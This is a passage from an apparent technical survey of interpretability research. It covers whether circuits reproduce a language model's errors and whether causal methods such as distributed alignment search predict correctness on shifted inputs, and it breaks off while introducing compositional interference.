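Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, split the prompts by whether the model had answered correctly. Within each group they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model:

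$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y)$$

where $y$ is the right answer, $\hat{y}_M$ the model's and $\hat{y}_C$ the circuit's. They call the first quantity correct agreement and the second error agreement. To count as agreeing on an error, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer.

On IOI they compared only the logits of the two names, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong one on 884 of 100,000 prompts. They tested Wang's circuit and circuits from three automatic methods. ACDC removes connections between components one at a time, as long as the output hardly changes. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. In these tests, all three methods tried to match the model's whole output distribution, including on prompts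 where the model was wrong. Under mean ablation (with averages as the replacements), the results were:

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

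There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that does not reproduce the model's error gives the right answer. Wang's circuit, which is meant to explain the model, therefore correctly answers about 85% of the prompts the model gets wrong.

Overall agreement hides this almost completely. Applying the rates for Wang's circuit to all 100,000 prompts gives:

| | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Overall agreement |
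|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 99,116 | 884 | |
| Wang's circuit agrees | 98,620 | 134 | 98.8% |
| "Always right" rule agrees | 99,116 | 0 | 99.1% |

The last row shows a rule that always names the right person. It has nothing to do with how GPT-2 works and cannot explain any of its errors, but its overall agreement is higher than the circuit's.

The results depend on the type of ablation. Zhang and colleagues also tried resample ablation, which replaces activations with those from a similar prompt, here one with three different names. Wang's circuit then reproduced 40.6% of the model's errors, but its agreement with the model on correct answers fell to 91.2%. The best result on IOI came from EAP-IG, which reproduced 51.4% of the errors, while choosing at random between the two names would reproduce half.

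Some circuits reproduce errors well. In the Docstring task, a four-layer model names the next argument in a Python function's documentation, choosing from 14 candidates, and it is wrong on 35% of prompts. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of these errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. But the gap between these two rates can also shrink because a circuit reproduces fewer correct answers. For the hand-made Docstring circuit, switching from mean to resample ablation cut the gap from 41 percentage points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

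Zhang and colleagues then tested six combinations of model and task, with models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights answering science questions or doing subtraction. Errors were much more common in some of these. Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38% of the harder science questions from which EAP-IG built its circuit. On new questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections still reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The rarity of errors therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

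Close calls explain part of the gap between agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors. A model may make many of its errors when its top two answers have similar logits, where almost any disturbance can change the outcome. The researchers therefore paired each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin. For Llama-3.1-8B on the harder science questions, using a circuit with 2% of the connections, this pairing lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% agreement on errors. That circuit is unreliable on close calls in general. Gemma still had a gap of 15 to 21 points after pairing on the easier questions at several circuit sizes.

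On IOI, matching correct answers and errors by margin hardly narrowed the gap in agreement. Wang's circuit still agreed with GPT-2 on 94.9% of the matched correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. Ablation seems to push GPT-2 towards the right name, since noise alone would flip answers with small margins in both directions at similar rates.

Giving errors more influence on the search helped only partly. When errors made up half the weight, agreement between ACDC's circuits and the model on IOI rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. A search on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave a similar result. Calibrating a circuit's output to match the model's overall error rate did not reliably recover the model's individual errors.

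### What the IOI circuit leaves out

To find the missing causes, Zhang and colleagues restored some of the attention heads that Wang's circuit omits, each at a particular position in the sentence. They looked for additions that reproduced more errors without losing many correct answers, and selected 63 of 3,574 candidates. On 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 got 225 wrong, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. As a control, they biased the original circuit towards the wrong name until it had lost the same share of correct answers, but error agreement reached only 20.4%. The restored heads therefore carry information about which prompts go wrong.

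Some of that information comes from the object in the sentence. In the hospital example, the restored heads supply information about the word "bone" that changes how the S-inhibition heads work. The name movers then copy the wrong name, and GPT-2 answers "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 errors that only the larger circuit reproduced. When they replaced the information from the object with that for "snack", the circuit gave the right answer on 107 of them. When they also held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so the object acts largely through these heads. A second route runs through the early processing of the right name, and patching in its effect on the name movers was enough to reproduce 35 of the errors.

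The experiment does not show why "bone" causes trouble, but it suggests that GPT-2's error rate should depend on the object. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found a strong dependence of this kind using a different method. They gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts when the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of 255 for the other seven objects. They let the model write freely and counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, including words such as "the". Their overall failure rate of 20% is therefore not comparable with the 0.9% that Zhang and colleagues report, and the two studies may be describing different errors.

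Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi searched for SAE features that are more active when the model fails. Of 24,576 features, the one most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". Their checks undermined the explanation that GPT-2 fails because it confuses two meanings of "keys". Ablating the feature did not help, as the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from 3 to 2. A probe on the raw activations predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929, and a probe on the top hundred features did no better, at 0.927. With four other random sets of prompts, a different feature ranked first every time, although the failure rate for "the keys" never fell below 75%.

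The link between "the keys" and failure can be used to predict failures for this model and type of prompt. But anyone could have found it by counting failures for each object, without looking at the activations. Once the researchers excluded the prompts with "the keys", the number of features with a statistically significant association with failure fell from 146 to 5.

### How ablation changes a circuit's surroundings

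A circuit's parts normally receive signals from parts outside it, and ablation replaces those signals. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion. The retained parts still compute, but their inputs may be unlike those in the intact model.

Nainani and colleagues had already found a clear case on IOI. They lengthened the prompt so that the right name occurred three times and the subject twice, which should make a method that discards repeated names fail. GPT-2's average lead for the right name fell from 3.5 logits to 1.2, but the lead in Wang's circuit stayed at about 3.2. The circuit therefore did far better than the model it was meant to describe.

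The difference arose because ablation had removed the competing signals that make the longer prompt hard for GPT-2. In the intact model, the heads that detect repeats can respond to either name, but in the circuit they receive input only from the second mention of the subject. Wang's team had left out the other paths because they had little effect on ordinary prompts. The circuit therefore suppresses the subject every time.

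Context distortion can also mislead researchers who are choosing between circuits. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size. On most tasks, they counted a circuit as better if it gave the model's own answer more often on new prompts. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in pretrained language models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. These mistakes lowered agreement with the model by an average of only one or two percentage points. The average drop could be much larger when the researchers ablated by setting activations to zero, reaching nearly 12 points for one method.

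They then selected 100 persistent mistakes and restored some of the intact model's signals. Faithfulness now favoured the better circuit in 96 cases, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of signals they considered was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, so the experiment shows that a circuit's surroundings can determine which circuit ranks higher, but not how often this happens. They also used resample ablation to measure which circuit was better, which may distort the comparison.

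### Circuits that change with the examples

Another problem is that a slightly different set of examples can yield a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied three standard tasks, including IOI, in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion weights each. They drew 100 random samples from each set of examples, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each sample. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.561. With that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average of at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable.

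Circuits that look different may carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models for a sequence-copying task, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. The circuits had different connections, but in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that a search finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

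This is reassuring for explaining successes but less so for explaining errors, because circuits with equal accuracy may fail on different inputs. In the toy model, A and B are interchangeable on ordinary inputs, but only A contains the flaw. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits greatly overstates their accuracy. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

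A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box. The search returned one circuit that was faithful on both tasks, although the circuit found for each task alone was not faithful on the other. They also compared variants of the same task, such as IOI with two people and with three. Each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If a model's errors cluster in one variant, a circuit built mostly from the others may miss the cause of those errors.

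Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to guarantee stability. Their method deletes each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, searches for a circuit in what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if there is strong evidence that the search would select it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of such runs. With 99.9% confidence, that component then stays in the circuit after any $r$ additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

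$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

For $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the ratio is 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers one change. Larger sets of examples allow more deletion, and the guarantee can then cover up to 59 changes. On IOI, the certified circuit in GPT-2 small and an ordinary EAP-IG circuit both had perfect accuracy, but the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections.

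But Anani and colleagues score accuracy on the task, which is the wrong measure for explaining errors. On unfamiliar prompts from a harder version of IOI, GPT-2 got 79% right and its certified circuit got 91%. The gap was larger for an image classifier they tested on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The full network classified 7% of them correctly and the certified circuits 94%, so the two must disagree on at least 87%. This test also gives each circuit only images of its own class, so a circuit that always outputs "crocodile" would get a perfect score on crocodiles. The guarantee is that the same components stay in the circuit, and a circuit can meet it while consistently leaving out the causes of error.

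### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from AI research, in which probes, SAEs and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

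The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to $B$ randomized versions of the network and count how many score at least as well as the real one. If that number is $k$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 100 randomized networks, of which 4 match the real one, $p$ is 5/101, or about 0.05. The paper tried this on BERT, an older language model. Probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on randomized versions of BERT. Random layers still pass on information about the words in the text, so a probe can succeed even if the network has computed nothing useful. The probe that predicted GPT-2's failures on IOI may have succeeded for the same reason, since a randomized GPT-2 would presumably also pass on the word "keys".

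The paper acknowledges that beating a randomized network is a low bar. A control closer to the claim can be more informative. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested whether the particular heads they had restored to the IOI circuit mattered, or whether any additions of the same kind would have helped. Restoring those heads had raised the share of GPT-2's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Random additions with a matching structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%, so roughly a quarter of the improvement could have come from adding heads at random.

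## Predicting correctness on unfamiliar inputs

A mechanism found on correct answers may still help to predict errors, because researchers can check whether the model uses it on a new input and predict a failure if it does not. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They fitted their methods on familiar prompts and tested them on altered ones, such as questions about prices in another currency. On most of the altered prompts, their best method predicted correctness better than ordinary probes and output confidence did. Later work on computer code has reproduced only part of this advantage.

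### Locating a variable in the activations

The method starts from a high-level causal model, a short description of steps that would solve the task. In the price-range task, Llama reads a lower bound $l$, an upper bound $u$ and an item's price $q$, and has to say whether the price falls between the bounds. The causal model is

$$P = [q > l], \qquad Q = [q < u], \qquad \text{answer} = P \wedge Q$$

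where $P$ and $Q$ are each true or false, and the answer is yes only if both are true.

This is how a programmer might solve the task, and Llama could be doing something else. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) looks for the place where the model stores each variable, if it stores it at all. It takes two prompts that the model answered correctly, a base and a source, and copies part of the source's activation into the base run:

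$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R R^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span a small subspace, and the swap changes the base activation only within that subspace. This is activation patching restricted to a few directions. If the subspace is a single direction $r$, and the base and source activations have components −2 and 3 along it, the swap adds $5r$ to the base.

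An automatic search adjusts $R$ until the swaps have the effects the causal model implies. For example, suppose the base price is too low, so $P$ is false, and the source price is above its lower bound. Copying $P$ from the source should change the base run's answer from no to yes. The share of swaps that produce the expected answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of base and source prompts, drawn from 1,024 correctly answered prompts. They found the lower-bound check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12, both at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price. Llama also seemed to use a shortcut, answering no as soon as the lower-bound check failed.

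### Two ways to score a new input

Counterfactual simulation inserts a variable from the test run into runs in which the model is known to have answered correctly. Suppose the researchers fitted $R$ on prices in dollars, but the test prompt asks whether £7.10 is between £5.50 and £8.25. They pick a verified run in which Llama correctly answered no because the item cost 4 dollars and the range was 6 to 9. Then they insert the lower-bound variable from the test run. If Llama correctly computed that £7.10 is above the lower bound, its answer in the verified run should change to yes. If the answer is still no, Llama probably did not compute this comparison correctly on the test prompt.

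The researchers repeat this with $k$ verified runs and compute

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{*}\right]$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer of verified run $i$ after the insertion, $y_i^{*}$ is the answer that the causal model implies, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If nine runs out of ten change to yes, the lower-bound check scores 0.9. Verified runs in which the item was too expensive serve to score the upper-bound check. A variant of the method uses the probability of the expected tokens in place of a count of matches.

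Using several runs matters because each has its own numbers and other details, which can also affect the answer. If $V$ is the variable and $B$ is everything else in the activations, the average over runs estimates how the answer $Y$ depends on the variable alone:

$$P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\left[P(Y \mid V, B)\right]$$

When the variable already holds the answer, the expected answer is the model's own output on the test prompt. If Llama outputs "Panama" as a city's country, the simulation checks whether the "country" variable from that run makes the verified runs output "Panama" too. This doesn't require knowing the right country, but if the model has firmly stored the wrong one, the verified runs will repeat the mistake and the score will be high.

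Value probing is cheaper because it only reads the variable. The researchers fit a linear classifier on the verified runs to tell the variable's possible values apart, and score a new input by the classifier's confidence in the likeliest value:

$$S(x) = \max_i \; p_i(R^{\top} h)$$

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.97 that the lower-bound check is true, the method predicts a correct answer. A probability of 0.55 is a warning sign, because the activation lies close to the boundary between true and false. Neither method learns from wrong answers, whereas an ordinary correctness probe needs examples of both correct and wrong answers. This is convenient when errors are rare, and it may also help when the inputs change, because errors on new inputs may not resemble the old ones.

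### Results on altered prompts

Huang and colleagues tested five tasks: the price ranges, a version of IOI, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), and obeying an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter. For each task, they altered the inputs in two ways, chosen to lower accuracy without changing the correct method for solving the task. Typos, for instance, cut accuracy on price ranges from 96% to 80%. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

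On familiar prompts, the new methods were not consistently the best. Counterfactual simulation reached an AUROC of 0.999 on IOI but 0.907 on price ranges, where a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955. On MMLU, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the same kind of probe (0.804) and output confidence (0.810). The causal model for MMLU covers only the multiple-choice format, with a variable for the position of the chosen option. It does not describe how Llama works out an answer in algebra or international law.

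The differences were larger on altered prompts. The table shows the AUROC in seven of the ten settings. The confidence column gives the best of four variants, which slightly favours confidence.

| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, pounds for dollars | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
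| City's country, Japanese labels | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| City's country, different example cities | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. The ordinary probe lost much of its accuracy. Changing the currency sign lowered it from 0.955 to 0.627, and rewording the IOI prompt lowered it to 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

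One experiment varied the size of the shift. Each prompt included two example cities from a single country, followed by a question about a city. With examples from Vietnam, Llama's accuracy was 89%, and the best confidence score predicted correctness as well as counterfactual simulation did (0.933 against 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and the confidence score's performance fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. There may be little reason to use the more elaborate method for mild shifts.

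Counterfactual simulation could outperform the ordinary probe on the last token because it uses activations from a better location and because it processes them differently. An ordinary correctness probe placed where DAS found the variable helps separate these two effects. On IOI with Chinese names, this probe scored 0.806, about halfway between the last-token probe and counterfactual simulation. On prices in pounds, it scored 0.693, much closer to the last-token probe. So the location helps, but the simulation added about as much on IOI and more on the prices.

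In these experiments, the researchers found by trial, not by prediction, which alterations make errors more common. They then predicted which individual answers would be wrong. Each prediction requires running the model on the test input.

### Why it might work, and what it costs

An ordinary probe may rely on a quirk of the familiar prompts that happens to correlate with errors. Changing the currency can break that correlation, but Llama still has to compare the price with the bounds. Huang and colleagues could predict correctness from the activations at many locations in the model on familiar prompts, but at very few on altered ones. At those few locations, an intervention also changed the answer. They conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour.

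The argument assumes that the model keeps solving the task in the same way. If it reaches the right answer to an altered prompt in a different way, counterfactual simulation will wrongly predict an error. This did not happen often enough here to spoil the results, but the alterations were fairly superficial.

A more serious limitation is that somebody has to supply the causal model. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research. On price ranges and IOI, anyone who can write down the causal model can also compute the right answer, so they don't need to predict whether Llama got it right. These tasks therefore test the principle but have little practical use. The country task is more realistic, because its causal model has only two steps, looking up a country and then writing it. On MMLU, which is closest to how people use language models, the method's advantage over confidence under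 distribution shift was at most a few points.

Counterfactual simulation also requires a lot of computation. Writing an answer of $N$ tokens takes $N$ passes through the network, and the simulation takes about $kN$ more. On price ranges, Huang and colleagues looked at up to 98 tokens of the answer, so checking one answer with ten verified runs would take up to 980 passes. They left out a 70-billion-weight model because of the computation required. Value probing avoids these extra runs, but it was less accurate than simulation in every row of the table.

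Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, propose an intervention that needs no causal model of the task. They find the word that a model seems about to write, then push the model's activations towards or away from that word in increasing steps until the answer changes. An answer that changes after a small push may be fragile. On a set of trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needed an average push of 0.15 times the activation's size when it was right and 0.05 times when it was wrong. Across three models and five sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. That is modest for a method that takes up to 100 extra runs per question, and the experiments did not include a shift between the fitting and test data.

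### A test on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested both of Huang and colleagues' methods on a harder and more useful problem. A model writes a program, rereads it, and answers yes or no when asked whether it is correct. The methods have to predict whether this answer is right. The two models tested, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, were poor judges of their own code, with balanced accuracies between 57% and 74%, where guessing gives 50%.

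The causal model here has a single variable, the verdict, and DAS looked for it in six dimensions of the activation at the last token of the prompt. Campos and colleagues fitted each method on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on the other two. The problems in the test were new as well. The average AUROCs were:

| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
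|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

The Qwen results are what one would expect from the earlier study. All three trained methods performed equally well before the language changed, and the two causal ones declined much less afterward. Value probing beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average (95% interval ±0.021). For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

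Changing the benchmark hurt performance more. When Campos and colleagues fitted the methods on contest puzzles and tested them on practical programming tasks, every trained method for Qwen scored between 0.45 and 0.49, below output confidence at 0.55. When they fitted on the practical tasks and tested on the puzzles, the causal methods reached 0.68 and 0.70, about as good as confidence, and the ordinary probe was close to guessing. The causal methods had no advantage, even across languages, when the target was whether the program itself was correct rather than whether the verdict was.

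Part of the explanation is that the methods mostly learn which problems are hard for the model. When the language changed, the trained methods were given two programs for the same problem, one that Qwen had judged correctly and one that it had misjudged, and ranked them correctly only about 62% of the time. The methods are better suited to choosing which problems need a proper test than to spotting a particular wrong judgment.

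Campos and colleagues also checked whether six dimensions transfer better just because there are few of them. For Qwen, random six-dimensional subspaces at the same layer reached 0.48 to 0.61 when the language changed, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the subspace DAS found, so the learned directions matter. But value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation with a small fraction of the computation, so the insertions added nothing. On Llama, by contrast, simulation was clearly better. The difference may be partly because a verdict has only two values, while a classifier for the country task has to separate 158 countries. This cannot fully explain it, because value probing also did badly on IOI, where the variable has two values.

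The result hardest to reconcile with the theory came from gpt-oss. In layers 17 to 21, swapping the subspace changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, so it was a causal variable by the usual test. But value probing in those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than with a random subspace. Huang and colleagues found something similar in Llama. Higher interchange accuracy generally went with better predictions, but the link disappeared once that accuracy came close to 1. This may be because a variable can control the answer without containing any information about whether the answer is right. Late in the network, the "verdict" variable may encode little more than the word "yes" or "no", in much the same way whether that answer is right or wrong.

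### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

These results show that a feature can play a causal role without being a good predictor. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that a good predictor need not play a causal role either. To predict how a whole model would generalise, the researchers trained 270 small transformers on data that two different rules fit equally well.

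Each model reads a string of brackets and classifies it as true or false. The counting rule makes a string true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires the brackets to match up properly. The training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `()))(`. All the models classified familiar strings with at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested them on strings such as `))((`, where the counts are equal but the nesting is wrong. Some models accepted nearly all of these and others rejected nearly all, so the models had learned different rules despite their similar accuracy on familiar strings.

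Li and colleagues looked at a model's attention on familiar strings to forecast which rule it would follow. If you count from the left in `()))(`, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones from the third position onwards. One might expect a model that follows the nesting rule to track such positions. The researchers called an attention head hierarchical if its attention at the end of the string separated these positions from the others in at least 80% of the relevant strings.

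Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to follow the nesting rule. Only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head, so lacking one was weaker evidence that a model would fail to follow it. This fits with earlier theoretical work. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) showed that transformers can solve bracket problems with many different attention patterns, including ones that make no sense to a human reader.

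For models held out of the analysis, the presence of a hierarchical head predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.85. The models' training settings, depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training), predicted it better, with an AUROC of 0.95, and using them did not require examining the models' internals. But when the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of settings, the hierarchical heads predicted better, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.54 for the training settings, which is close to guessing.

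Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads cause the behaviour. They ablated attention by making every head spread it evenly over all earlier tokens. They found two main kinds of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. Sign-matching heads do so only if closing brackets still outnumber opening ones at the end of the string, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. Ablation made models that had violation-detecting heads on the unfamiliar strings follow the nesting rule less, as expected, but made models that had sign-matching heads follow it more. Sign-matching heads were just as good a sign that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though they made it follow the rule less.

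The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). This is a problem for any method that, like DAS, identifies causal roles on familiar inputs and relies on those roles for other inputs. Some behaviour may not appear on familiar inputs at all. Eighteen of the one-layer models classified the unfamiliar strings solely by whether the first bracket was an opening one, which they did not do on familiar strings.

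### Does a predictor have to be a cause?

A feature can reliably predict a behaviour without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. In the bracket models, training may produce both the nesting rule and the sign-matching heads, in which case the heads would be a good sign of the rule whatever their own effect. However, the heads are not an ideal counterexample to the claim that only features the model uses predict well. Removing them changes the model's behaviour, so the model does use them, but their effect is the opposite of what the correlation suggests.

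A second experiment by Li and colleagues separates the two ideas more clearly, but its prediction is weaker. They studied 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move "does" to the front, but one that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will move "doesn't". Models with a head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary were more likely to get this right, but ablating those heads changed almost nothing. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% generalised correctly. The published figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 did, so finding the head improves the forecast only a little. The forecast's AUROC on held-out models was 0.76.

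Together with the results on code, this makes the strong claim hard to defend. A causal role is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to predict behaviour. A weaker claim still has decent support: when several features predict equally well on familiar inputs, the ones that affect the answer are more likely to keep predicting well when the inputs shift. This held for Llama on most of the altered prompts and for Qwen across programming languages, but not for gpt-oss.

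A feature may not predict correctness better than output confidence does, even when its causal role has been well tested. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used three kinds of intervention, including DAS, to test the causal role of the part of the activations that represents correctness in 11 models. Probes predicted correctness better than confidence did on questions designed around common misconceptions, where models tend to be confidently wrong, but only matched it on ordinary questions.

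Li and colleagues needed dozens of comparable models to learn which attention patterns go with which rule, and they acknowledge that this may not be possible for large models. A company with one expensive model cannot train 269 more for comparison, but it can collect thousands of correct answers from that model and apply DAS, at least on tasks where somebody can write down a causal model.

Neither approach has yet had much success on difficult reasoning. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set up a competition with a more ambitious task, which is to predict whether a model that has correctly solved an olympiad mathematics problem would still solve most altered versions of it, such as ones with different side lengths for a triangle. Entrants may use the model's activations, weights or output probabilities. In the organisers' own trials on a model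 with 8 billion weights, a probe on the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and both results varied by 7 to 10 percentage points.

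## Predicting failures from the geometry of features

The previous section's methods for predicting individual answers require running the model on each new input. To find out which facts a model will get wrong in Hungarian, a developer would first need the questions in Hungarian. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict failures without such inputs. They measure the direction that represents each of two concepts in the model, and use the angle between the directions to predict whether the model will fail when a task combines the concepts. If this works, a developer could rank thousands of untested combinations and collect data only for the riskiest.

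The prediction comes from a theory about superposition, in which features share dimensions and their directions overlap. The theory has to explain why overlap causes errors, because a decoder can in principle undo it.

### Why a decoder can undo the overlap

Suppose an activation contains two features with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$,

$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are directions of length 1 at an angle $\theta$. The obvious way to read the first feature is to take the dot product of $h$ with $a_1$, which gives $z_1 + z_2\cos\theta$. At 90 degrees the cosine is 0 and the reading is correct. At 30 degrees the cosine is 0.87, so most of the second feature leaks into the reading of the first.

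*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose two features are stored along $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.87, 0.5)$, which are 30 degrees apart, and the first is read with $b_1 = (1, -1.73)$. Then $b_1 \cdot a_1 = 1$ and, up to rounding, $b_1 \cdot a_2 = 0$. If the activation is $h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2$ and contains nothing else, then $b_1 \cdot h = z_1$, so the overlap between the two features causes no error in the reading.

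If the activation also contains random noise, the overlap matters. The vector $b_1$ has length 2, so it doubles the noise in the reading. In general, the exact decoder multiplies the noise by $1/\sin\theta$:

| Angle | Cosine | Interference score | Noise in the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 × |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.15 × |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.43 | 2 × |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.49 | 5.8 × |

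(The interference score is the measure that Lu and colleagues use, defined below.) A cleverer decoder would not help much. Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad (2009), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise*, give a lower limit on the mean squared error of any unbiased method,

$$\text{MSE} \geq \sigma^2\, \text{Tr}\big((A^\top A)^{-1}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and the columns of $A$ are the directions of the active features. For two features this equals $2\sigma^2/\sin^2\theta$. It is four times as large at 30 degrees as at 90, which again means a doubling of the typical error.

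When there are more features than dimensions, exact recovery also requires that only a few features are active at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, of which 100 are active. An algorithm that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation needs about 920 dimensions to recover them. A linear decoder needs about 20,000, even if small errors are allowed. A typical transformer has around 4,000, which is enough for the first method but not the second. Whether it can recover its own features therefore depends on how its later layers decode them, which is still unknown.

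### Compositional interference

Lu and colleagues propose that models recover overlapping features imperfectly, which they call lossy superposition. Errors should then be more common when the concepts in a task have similar directions. Their measure of this is compositional interference (CI),

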